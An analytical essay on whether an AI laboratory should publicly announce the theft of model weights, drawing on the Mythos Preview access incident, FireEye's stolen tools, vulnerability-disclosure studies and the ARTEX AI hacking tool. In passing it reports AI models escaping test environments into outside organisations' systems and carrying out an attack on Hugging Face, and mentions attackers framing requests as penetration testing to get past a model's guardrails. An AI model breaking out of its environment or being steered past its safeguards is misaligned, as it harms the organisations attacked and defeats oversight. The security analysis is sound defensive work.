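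Once the hardware is in place, running a model can be cheap. AISI had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Those figures are based on the prices of companies that share their machines among many customers, so a group running a stolen model alone would probably pay more.

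### How long a stolen copy stays scarce

A stolen model is worth seeking only while it can do things that freely available models cannot. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. Epoch measured the gap for each day by finding the last date when no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was six months when Epoch counted an open model as having caught up only if its estimated score was strictly higher than the closed model's.

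Suppose a thief takes a model two months after its release. The laboratory announces the theft a month later, and a buyer who reads the news needs another month to find the seller and set up the hardware. If an open model of similar ability appears four months after the release, it arrives just as the buyer gets started. If it takes seven months, the buyer has a three-month advantage. If the model is instead stolen three months before its planned release, and the other delays are the same, the buyer's advantage is five to eight months.

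The four-month figure is probably too low for the models that matter most here. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. It also warns that laboratories do not always release their most capable models, so its comparison omits the unreleased ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show.

The estimated lag is somewhat longer for hacking ability. AISI found that leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months. A lag of that length can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for cyber tasks at its release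 but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

These averages may not hold after a sudden advance. AISI measured some of its largest jumps in models' hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will catch up on the same schedule. It also tested only cyber capabilities. A stolen model that could give unusual help with biological weapons might stay scarce for much longer, particularly if developers of open models deliberately kept that ability out of their releases. News that such a model was for sale would then remain useful for longer to a buyer who could find the seller and had the laboratory and skills to act on the model's advice.

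## Would it bring new attackers to the laboratory?

News that somebody has stolen an AI laboratory's weights should raise other groups' estimates of their own chances of breaking in, and a group that had thought an attack hopeless may decide to try. It would target the laboratory's other models or a competitor's. Companies raised much the same worry when the US Securities and Exchange Commission was debating whether to make listed firms disclose breaches.

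### How far one theft should change a group's estimate

This depends partly on how many others the group thinks have tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group thinks the laboratory's defences are equally likely to be weak or strong. It believes that an attack would succeed 20 per cent of the time against weak defences and 2 per cent of the time against strong ones. Its estimate before the news is therefore

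0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11.

Then the group reads about the theft. If it assumes that nobody but the thief ever tried, the thief's success is ten times more likely with weak defences than with strong ones. The group should become about 91 per cent confident that the defences are weak, and its estimate rises to

0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.02 ≈ 0.18.

If the group instead assumes 50 separate attempts, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded against weak defences. But the chance of at least one success against strong defences is also 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The theft is then much weaker evidence, so the group's confidence that the defences are weak rises to only 61 per cent, and its estimate to 13 per cent.

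The leading laboratories are obvious targets, so the second assumption is probably closer to the truth. Real readers may still infer more than the news supports. In April 2026, after news that members of an online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, David Lindner of the software security company Contrast Security said that China must have breached it already. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes him but reports no evidence for the claim. If an experienced security officer reasons this way, a criminal group might too.

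The laboratory's repairs work in the opposite direction. After a theft it will presumably close the route the thief used, replace passwords and keys, and watch its network more closely. If this halves every attacker's chance of success, a group that knows about the repairs should cut its estimate from 18 per cent to 9, below the 11 per cent it started with. In this example, a reduction of about 40 per cent would cancel the effect of the news.

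But a laboratory that stays silent can make the same repairs. Suppose that ten groups would attack in the next year and that repairs reduce each group's true chance of success from 10 per cent to 5. With silence, the expected number of further thefts is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If an announcement attracts five more groups, the number is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75. That is lower than the one theft expected with silence and no repairs, but 0.25 higher than with silence and repairs. The repairs count in favour of announcing only if publicity makes them more thorough. If public pressure pushed the chance of success down to 3 per cent, the expected number would be 15 × 0.03 = 0.45, slightly lower than with silence.

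There is some evidence that one laboratory's disclosure can lead another to find a problem it had missed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. According to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026), Anthropic began checking the records of its own tests two days later and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic published its findings on July 30 and followed up a month later with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These incidents involved AI models leaving their test environments, not theft, so the case is weak evidence of how laboratories respond to thieves.

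### Why one crime often follows another

Criminologists use the term "repeat victimisation" for the tendency of people and places that have suffered one crime to suffer another. They have two main explanations, and both can apply to the same target. In the "flag" account, the first crime reveals a lasting weakness. A house whose back door is hidden from the street attracts burglars before and after the first burglary, and the burglary itself doesn't change the risk. In the "boost" account, the first crime raises the risk, because the burglar now knows the layout and what is left to steal, and may come back or tell a friend.

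A laboratory may be attacked again because it has a lasting weakness, such as giving too many contractors access to its systems, or because the first thief left with passwords, internal documents or a good understanding of the network. Either can happen without an announcement, since anyone who looks can find the weakness and the returning thief already knows what an announcement would reveal. With publicity, strangers could also hear about the crime and decide to attempt their own.

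Even if companies often suffer several breaches in a row, this would not prove that announcing the first breach causes the later ones. Fireworks AI had two break-ins in October 2026. The second could have been a coincidence, or it could have resulted from a lasting weakness, information taken in the first break-in, or new attackers who had heard about it.

To isolate the effect of publicity, a researcher would have to compare companies whose breaches became public with similar companies whose breaches stayed secret. Secret breaches are hard to find because they don't appear in public records. Attacks are also hard to count, because a company that has just announced a breach searches more carefully for intruders and will probably find more of them, even if no more people are attacking it. For AI laboratories, the evidence consists of only a few incidents, with no count of attacks before and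 after each became public.

### The Mythos Preview incident

The closest AI case began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said only selected organisations would get it, so that they could secure their own software first. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* gives the dates.

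Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the person's account. The group combined one member's access as a contractor with information leaked from another company.

Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Landymore reported in *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI* that the company had found no evidence of any unauthorised access to Mythos. This conflicts with the other accounts and is probably a misreading of the same statement.

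The group reportedly used Mythos, one of the world's most capable hacking tools, to build simple websites. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* attributes this to a lack of malicious interest, while SiliconANGLE reports that the users avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them. Both explanations may be true, but the second is less reassuring because such users might attempt offensive tasks once they had their own copy.

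Anthropic described what is probably the same incident in a risk report published on August 14, which The Next Web summarises in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained a key and used models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took weights or customer data.

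The dates fit Bloomberg's story well, since April 7 to April 21 is two weeks. But The Next Web does not connect the two, and the details differ. Bloomberg's source described a forum with one member who worked for a contractor, while the risk report describes several contractors. Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that it was also unclear in April which vendor was involved.

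Two other claims are hard to check. One, from Bloomberg's source, is that the group had also reached other unreleased Anthropic models. The other is that nobody did anything dangerous. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, thezvi reports that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the biological risk low, but worries more that somebody used the access for distillation.

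The incident is useful evidence about what attracts people to a restricted model and what they need to get access to it, although no weights were stolen.

### Did publicity draw the group?

Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software, which sells software security products, thought so. He told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was "effectively a challenge", much like a hacking contest in which a claim of unauthorised access counts as a win. The timing gives this some support, because the group got in on the day the model was announced. The group may also have known about the model earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Fortune had already revealed the model's existence after a security lapse left details about it in a publicly accessible database. Anyone who followed that story knew that Anthropic had an impressive new model and had been careless with information about it.

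The launch announcement probably did not create this group of attackers, since it could hardly have recruited and equipped them within a day. Its members belonged to a forum devoted to finding out about unreleased AI models, and TechRadar reports that they had reached other Anthropic models before. They also already had a colleague with access. More likely, people who were already looking learned from the publicity which model was worth looking for.

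The April 7 announcement advertised what the model could do, which made breaking in more valuable, but it contained no news that Anthropic's defences had failed. The case therefore supports the view that publicity can make a target more attractive, but it is weak evidence that news of a breach makes attackers more confident.

Information leaked elsewhere seems to have mattered much more. The group used data from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models, to help work out where Anthropic kept the model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that attackers had reached Mercor through a compromised open-source tool and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. This resembles the boost account, except that the first crime raised the risk for a different company.

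A headline reading only "hackers breach Mercor" would not have given the group that information. It might still have done harm by prompting someone to look for the leaked data, but it would have been of little use without that data and a contractor's access.

A laboratory that discovers its model's weights have been stolen should find out what else the thief took. Stolen documents about its network, or about how it works with suppliers, could help other attackers whether or not the laboratory announces the theft. The laboratory can change its own systems in private, but its suppliers and partners will only know to change theirs if somebody tells them.

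The period after Bloomberg's story is a slightly better test, because by then anyone could read that a small group had got in. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes hackers using the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but not Mythos, so there is no sign that the publicity led to a wave of malicious use. This is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and the cases involve people misusing its models rather than trying to break into the company.

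In October, researchers at the company Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages, but no weights, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They were testing the defences and reported what they found, so they are not an example of criminals responding to the news from April. Their success still shows that six months of repairs after a publicised incident had not made Anthropic's business systems hard to enter. The weights may be much better protected than the personnel files, which is one reason a breach of one system is weak evidence about the security of another.

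### What attackers can already read about laboratory security

The announcement of a theft would be much more informative if outsiders believed that laboratories were secure. Public documents give them little reason to.

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights, defined by the attackers that each level should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
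|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who spend modest effort on any one target |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

The Financial Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (December 4, 2026) reported that two people familiar with the matter put Anthropic and OpenAI at level 3 on this scale or just below it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, based on a Reuters story, adds that Reuters could not verify this independently.

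Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes one expert on the record, Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against a country like China. To do better, they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and limit employees' access, all of which would slow their work. The companies did not really contradict her in the replies that Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports. Anthropic accepted that it must invest more to withstand advanced state attacks, and OpenAI said that security was a priority and that it had several layers of protection.

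If Rosen is right that the laboratories are just below level 3, a good criminal gang or a dishonest employee may be able to find gaps to use, as well as a government. Most press accounts concluded instead that the laboratories can stop criminals but not governments, which describes a laboratory at level 3. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, for example, explains level 3 in this way.

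Anthropic had said much of this itself. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's report on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic designs its weight protection to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The design explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders, and governments that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer could withstand such attackers. It also expects stealing the weights to become more tempting as other ways of extracting a model's abilities are closed.

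The report lists ten of Anthropic's security controls, such as limits on how much data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but removed the caveats from the public version and did not say which six controls they applied to. It was willing to let attackers know roughly how strong its defences were, but withheld details that would help them get past those defences.

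### What one announcement would add

A government with a capable hacking agency would learn very little about its own chances from such an announcement. It can already read that the laboratories do not claim to be able to keep it out, and its spies have probably tested the defences. Officials have also given foreign intelligence services a reason to break in by saying publicly what is worth stealing. In the same week as the Financial Times story, the US National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies threatened current encryption. According to World Journal, the agency said that an adversary who obtained them, by theft or its own research, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data.

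An announcement that named one state as the thief could draw more attackers. That state's rivals might decide that they needed the model too and try to steal a copy from the laboratory, even if the news did not change how likely they thought they were to succeed.

Non-state groups could learn more, because the laboratories claim to be able to stop them. How much they learn depends on who the thief was. If a foreign intelligence service took the weights, the announcement confirms what Anthropic has already published, and a criminal gang has no good reason to think it could do the same. If an ordinary gang or an employee with no special skills took them, the news contradicts the laboratory's public claims. Other gangs should then considerably raise their estimates of their own chances of success, and they might do so for competing laboratories too.

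CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's claim that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. If that is even partly true, security that was adequate against gangs last year may not be adequate now, and a gang that reads about a state's theft has less reason to assume it couldn't use the same method. But better tools would encourage such a gang even without an announcement. And a gang that stole the weights of a very large model would still have to find the hardware to run it, unless it only wanted to sell the files or demand a ransom.

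My guess would be that the effect is close to zero for capable governments and small for most criminals.

The announcement is most likely to attract new attackers if an unsophisticated thief succeeded, the weakness is still open, and other laboratories share it. Before announcing the theft, the laboratory can fix the weakness and privately warn its competitors. It also does not have to volunteer that the thief was unskilled.

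How the laboratory found out may be just as revealing. In the April incident, the route to Mythos Preview stayed open for about two weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outsider. An attacker could infer that the company's monitoring had missed the activity, which is more useful than knowing that a breach occurred. In October, Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of Cathedral's activity before the researchers reported it, and that it cut off their access the same day. If true, such details might deter some attackers.

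## What followed when stolen attack tools and software flaws were announced?

The American security company FireEye faced much the same decision as the laboratory in late 2020, when somebody stole the tools used by its "red teams", who look for weaknesses in clients' networks by attacking them with permission. FireEye announced the theft about two weeks after it noticed the intruder.

### What FireEye released and what it withheld

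In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) told Congress how FireEye discovered the intrusion. An alert showed that someone had registered a second phone to receive an employee's login codes, and it was not the employee. More than 100 staff joined the investigation. FireEye concluded that the intruders worked for a foreign intelligence service because they were so careful and so selective about what they looked for.

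On December 8, FireEye (2020) announced the theft and published hundreds of detection rules, which security programs use to recognize a particular tool in a file or in network traffic. The rules were written for freely available programs such as Snort and ClamAV, so defenders could use them without being FireEye customers. FireEye also listed the software flaws that people should fix to make the tools less effective. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, counted 16 flaws on the list and worked to make sure its own products covered them.

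FireEye did not publish the tools. Fortune (2020) reported that the company also did not name the country it suspected, although a person familiar with the investigation pointed to hackers close to the Russian government. FireEye did not explain how the intruders had got in, because it did not yet know.

The rules showed outsiders roughly what the thief had, but did not give them working copies of the tools. Picus Security's *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTPs) Utilized by FireEye’s Red Team Tools* used the rules to sort the stolen tools into types, including those that FireEye had built itself, although some rules contained too little information for this.

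On the day FireEye announced that its attack tools had been stolen, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said in its alert *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) that it had received no reports of the tools being misused. Eleven weeks later, FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said the company still had no evidence that any attacker had used them.

It is hard to know how much the announcement contributed to this. The rules may have made the tools too easy to detect, but the tools were also not especially valuable. None of them exploited a "zero-day", a flaw that is not yet publicly known, and FireEye had already released many of them. An intelligence service capable of breaking into FireEye probably had better ones. *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) quotes press coverage that made a similar comparison with the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers published. Those were probably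 more useful, and attackers used them to do more than $10 billion of damage.

The FireEye case is still evidence against the idea that news of a theft makes the stolen goods spread quickly. The story was on front pages, yet eleven weeks later there was no sign that anyone except the thief had the tools. But other groups would try harder to get a copy of a model worth much more than FireEye's tools.

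### How the investigation led to SolarWinds

After the announcement, FireEye's investigators kept looking for how the intruders had got in. When they had exhausted almost every other lead, they took apart Orion, a network management program that FireEye had bought from SolarWinds. They found about 4,000 lines of malicious code, according to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*. The attackers had hidden the code in an official update, which went to some 18,000 customers.

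FireEye told SolarWinds about the malicious code on December 12 and published ways to detect it the next day. It then worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to trigger a "kill switch" that stopped the code from running. The kill switch did not remove the attackers from networks they had already entered. According to CyberScoop, the victims were nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies.

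This discovery came after the public announcement, but Mandia attributes it to FireEye's own forensic work, which had started before the announcement and would presumably have continued without it. FireEye had also asked for help privately. In Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach*, NSA head Paul Nakasone says that Mandia's information helped the agency uncover key technical details of the attack, including the vulnerability at its root.

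The second announcement, on December 13, is more likely to have helped the public. Mandia said that the victims did not know they had been compromised until the police or a business partner told them. Customers could use the published signs of the malicious code to check for it without waiting to be told. A laboratory could have similar information if it traced the theft of its weights to a supplier that other companies also used.

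In 2019, FireEye itself released two free attack tools that automated the theft of encryption keys from a Microsoft login system. An intruder could use the keys to get into cloud accounts, and the SolarWinds attackers used the same technique. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Questions for Kevin Mandia, Chief Executive Officer, FireEye, Inc* (2021), Senator Ron Wyden asked whom FireEye had warned. The company replied that it had not used its formal process for reporting flaws because it considered this a technique rather than a vulnerability. It said it had mentioned the subject informally to a Microsoft employee and in several talks.

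Wyden did not claim that the attackers used FireEye's copies, and they may have worked out the technique themselves. But publishing the programs created a risk that announcing the 2020 theft did not, because anybody could download and run them.

### Do attacks increase when a flaw becomes public?

FireEye is a single case, but researchers have much more data on software flaws, because security specialists have argued for decades about whether to publish them. Under "full disclosure", whoever finds a flaw publishes the details immediately, even if no fix exists.

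Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records from 11 million computers whose owners ran Symantec antivirus software and had agreed to share data. Symantec had logged the programs that people downloaded, including malicious ones that nobody recognised at the time. The researchers could therefore search the old logs for the first appearance of a malicious file that exploited a known flaw. If the file had appeared before the flaw became public, somebody had been using the flaw in secret.

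A study of 11 million computers found 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited secretly before the flaws were disclosed between 2008 and 2011. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

The top of that range is a poor estimate of the effect of disclosure. The researchers counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections after it, so part of the jump may come from the change of method. For nine of the 18 flaws, the detection records begin weeks or months after disclosure. The researchers also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, so nobody can say how far the attacks would have spread without disclosure.

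Disclosure also sometimes coincided with the public release of attack code, so the news may not have been the only change. Bilge and Dumitras had a release date for attack code for only four of the flaws, and in each case it was within a day of disclosure. Attackers who could not have written the code themselves could then use it.

The same study contains a strong argument against silence, because a few attackers had been using these flaws for an average of ten months against people who did not know they needed protection.

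### A study with a comparison group

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on published and secret flaws. They used data from 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, which make attacks easier to recognise. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. A flaw could be secret, published without a patch, or published with one. The secret flaws later became public, which is how the researchers knew to look for them.

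The results depend on the method. The table gives the estimated change in attacks per computer per day.

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes between periods | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Comparing each flaw with itself over time | +0.11 | +0.17 |
| Also allowing for time since publication and patching | Sharp rise, then a decline | About −31, then a gradual rise |

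Publishing a flaw appears to bring more attacks under all three methods, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. The 0.74 figure is the average of eight estimates, one for each step from one period to the next. The first three, which range from 1.66 to 2.58, account for nearly all of it, and each has a standard error of about 2. The other five lie between −0.31 and 0.15. In the raw data, secret flaws attracted slightly more attacks than published flaws without a patch, 0.55 a day against 0.45. Because published flaws without a patch attracted only 0.45 attacks a day, it is also hard to believe that a patch prevented 31 a day.

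The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, but only 16 days after one became public with a patch. Arora and colleagues infer that patches help attackers, who can study a repair to learn what was broken. So even a message meant only for defenders can show attackers what to do if it is specific enough.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared full disclosure of software flaws with methods that limit who learns the details. With full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more potential targets, and the first attack was likely to come sooner. But a seminar summary from Temple University adds that the total volume of attacks did not change. The attacks came earlier, and each flaw stopped being useful to attackers sooner.

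Every flaw in that comparison became public in some form, so the study is more relevant to whether a laboratory should publish how the thief got in than to whether it should announce the theft. It suggests that the laboratory should withhold those details until other companies with the same weakness have had time to fix it.

How much time they would have is less certain. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks began within 30 days of disclosure for 42 per cent of the flaws that were disclosed between 2008 and 2011 and later exploited. That figure and the honeypot averages describe hackers who worked without modern AI, so a laboratory should not base its plans on those numbers. In September 2026, a senior FBI official told CyberScoop that AI was making attackers faster and more capable, and another said that organisations had to patch more often because people were finding flaws so quickly.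 Neither official gave a number of days.

### How a flaw differs from a stolen model

A report of a software flaw contains much of what an attacker needs, while news of a theft gives its readers nothing to try. Someone who reads that a certain mail server mishandles long passwords, for example, can start looking for that server the same afternoon. Arora and colleagues expected publication to increase attacks by making more attackers aware of a flaw and by making the code to exploit it easier to get. A plain announcement of a theft could only raise awareness, so it would probably cause less harm than the flaw studies suggest.

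They would apply much more directly if the laboratory revealed so much that its announcement was also a flaw report. It might say, for example, that the thief had come in through an unrepaired flaw in a popular cloud product, or that the stolen model had found serious flaws in a particular brand of router.

The comparison with software flaws is less reassuring when it comes to repairs. A flaw becomes less useful as people patch their machines, which limits the harm from publishing it. Patches don't make a stolen model less useful, so if an announcement did help another capable group get the model, that group could keep using it for as long as it had the hardware and found nothing better.

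Defenders would also gain less from the announcement of a stolen model. FireEye could write its detection rules because it had copies of the stolen programs and knew what to look for. A model can write a different program for each target, and its developer can't list all those programs in advance. FireEye's good outcome is therefore weak evidence that an announcement would neutralise a stolen model.

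Patches also protect against ordinary flaws less than they could, because many machines go unpatched, as they did before WannaCry. When Bilge and Dumitras wrote their paper, 58 per cent of the antivirus signatures for the 18 flaws they studied were still detecting attacks, some more than three years after disclosure.

### The FBI's warning about ARTEX

In November 2026 the FBI publicly warned about ARTEX, an open-source program that directs AI agents to break into networks. A developer calling himself "Autumn-27" had released it in July on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and said that he meant it for authorised security testing. He took it down on October 8 after reports of abuse, but by then other people had copies that nobody could take back, and somebody was selling a version called ARTEX PRO.

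The FBI issued its notice on November 13 and, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026), marked it for unrestricted sharing. The notice said various malicious groups had used ARTEX since at least August, and that it let people with very little technical skill run complicated attacks. Some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, a figure that Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) traces to Microsoft. The figure measures the length of a break-in, not the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use. The FBI advised organisations to list every system exposed to the internet, including neglected ones such as supplier portals, and to restrict access to their cloud controls.

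The notice also contained information that a criminal could use. ARTEX needs an outside model to run. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, partly for their "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". A beginner could learn from the notice which tool to look for, which model to connect and how to word the request.

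The FBI presumably noticed this and decided the warning was worth it. That does not prove the FBI was right, but many attackers already had the tool when it made the decision. A laboratory would be in a similar position if the thief had posted the weights online. If a single thief still held them, the laboratory's announcement would give away less than the FBI's did.

### ARTEX before and after the warning

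Attackers were using ARTEX heavily before November 13. They had stolen personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another campaign, they targeted customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup. Infosecurity Magazine says they gained access to more than 2,250 customer systems, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) explains that the number refers to attempted logins, not confirmed breaches.

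The security firm CrowdStrike had reported that a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days (The Vanguard USA, *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, 2026). Between October 3 and November 5, Amazon's decoy systems recorded activity that Amazon attributed to ARTEX with moderate confidence. In one campaign, the attackers stole access keys for AI models and used them to pay for the search for more keys. By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet but could not tell how many belonged to criminals.

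More cases came to light after the warning. Hackaday (2026) relays reports that intruders had probably used ARTEX to enter an unclassified system that US intelligence agencies use to analyse public information. Unnamed sources told the news site Nextgov that somebody had used it in a minor intrusion at the Defense Department's Cyber Defense Command.

These reports appeared after the FBI's notice, but the attacks may have begun before it, since the intruders may have been inside for weeks. Even if the attacks began after the notice, ARTEX was already spreading, and some attackers would have found it without the notice. The notice may also have made investigators more likely to recognise ARTEX in break-ins they would previously have blamed on something else.

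The FBI did not publish a total number of victims, so there is no simple count to compare before and after the warning. Hackaday describes data that covers both periods. The security companies Okta and Permiso saw AI agents signing up for accounts on their customers' websites from June onwards, especially in October and November, so the increase began before the warning. Some of the agents must have been running software other than ARTEX, which did not come out until July.

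A better test would compare ARTEX with similar tools that the FBI did not name in its warning. Okta and Permiso tested three of these: Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and pentestcode. If attacks with ARTEX rose sharply in the weeks after November 13 and attacks with the other three did not, this would be some evidence that the warning had drawn attackers to it. The counts would have to come from decoy systems that checked for all four tools in the same way throughout, because defenders who had read the warning would search harder for ARTEX.

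## What could the public and small defenders do with the warning?

A clinic can follow the FBI's advice to list its exposed systems without knowing how ARTEX works, and it could respond to news of a stolen model in much the same way. But the announcement helps only if it leads people to take steps they would otherwise have skipped or delayed.

### Which actions depend on knowing about the theft?

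| Who | What they could do | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics, water utilities and other small organisations | Install updates faster, isolate old systems, test backups | Attackers may soon have a stronger tool |
| Volunteer software projects | Fix the most dangerous flaws first | The same, and ideally what kinds of flaw the model finds |
| DNA synthesis companies | Check orders and customers more strictly | A model can help with biological weapons |
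| Individuals | Distrust urgent requests for money, freeze their credit | Convincing fraud may increase |
| Cloud and model-hosting companies | Look for the stolen copy | The theft happened, and how to recognise the files |
| The laboratory's customers and suppliers | Replace passwords and keys, look for intruders | Somebody broke in, and roughly when |

The first four groups could act on a general warning. An old computer that controls a pump is safer off the internet whether or not anybody has stolen a model. Restoring files from a backup onto a spare machine tests whether the backup works, and is worth doing before any attack that locks an organisation's data.

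Volunteers who maintain software could start by fixing flaws that a stranger can exploit over the internet without a password. The laboratory still has the model, so it could help by searching their code for the flaws that the thief would find. It could offer this help without mentioning the theft.

Cloud companies need to know about the theft to search for the stolen files. The laboratory could give them a digital fingerprint of the files, but it would stop matching if the thief compressed or retrained the model. The companies could also look for customers who rent dozens of powerful chips and can't explain why. The laboratory could contact the large cloud companies privately, since there are few of them, and it would not want to publish clues that show the thief what to disguise. A public announcement would also reach smaller hosts that the laboratory didn't think to contact, and users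 who might report a suspiciously good new model.

The laboratory's customers and suppliers also need specific news. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in at the company and advised users to replace their access tokens, the codes that let software into their accounts, and to review recent activity. Few people would have taken those steps after a general warning about AI and hacking.

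So small defenders mostly don't need to hear about the theft to know what to do. If the news helps them, it's mainly by persuading them to do it now.

### Why the warning is worth more against hacking

Millions of organisations run software that they could update or disconnect this week. The laboratory can't list them all, but each can reduce its own risk without waiting for anyone else. An update also protects against every other attacker who would have used the flaw it fixes. If freely available models match the stolen one six months later, the organisations that hurried will have done work they needed to do anyway.

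A member of the public who hears that a stolen model could help make a biological weapon has far fewer options. Protecting people against a disease takes longer than patching software, and there is no vaccine yet against an unknown germ. Hospitals could watch for unusual illnesses and laboratories could lock up dangerous samples, but most households could do little.

DNA synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order, are the main exception. Many compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. After a warning, they could send more orders to a human reviewer. This would not stop someone who already has the material or finds a company that doesn't screen, and a model might suggest a sequence that screening software fails to recognise.

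Such companies are few compared with clinics and software projects. The laboratory or a government could contact most of them directly, so publicly announcing the biological capability would add little protection, and it would spread the idea in the field where novelty matters most. If a model can help with both hacking and biology, the laboratory could warn the public about the hacking and give the biological details only in private notices.

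### Shouldn't defenders assume this already?

A sceptic can say that a well-run organisation already assumes attackers have powerful AI. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, which its own models had carried out. In the report, OpenAI advised organisations in every industry to plan for persistent, coordinated attacks by AI agents and to treat them as a credible near-term threat. A clinic that followed this advice would learn little from hearing that another capable model had been stolen.

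Repeated warnings may also make people stop listening. A warning that attackers may have better tools is true every month, so a manager reading it for the twelfth time has no obvious reason to act this time.

The reply is that knowing about a danger in general rarely gets anybody a budget. A dated event lets a technician tell the director why the booking system has to go offline on Thursday. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing an old server costs a clinic $20,000 in equipment and lost appointments, that a successful attack would cost it $500,000, and that the new server would halve the chance of one. If the clinic puts that chance at 6 per cent, the replacement saves an expected

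0.5 × 0.06 × $500,000 = $15,000,

which is less than it costs. If news of the theft raises the clinic's estimate to 10 per cent, the saving is $25,000 and the work is worth doing.

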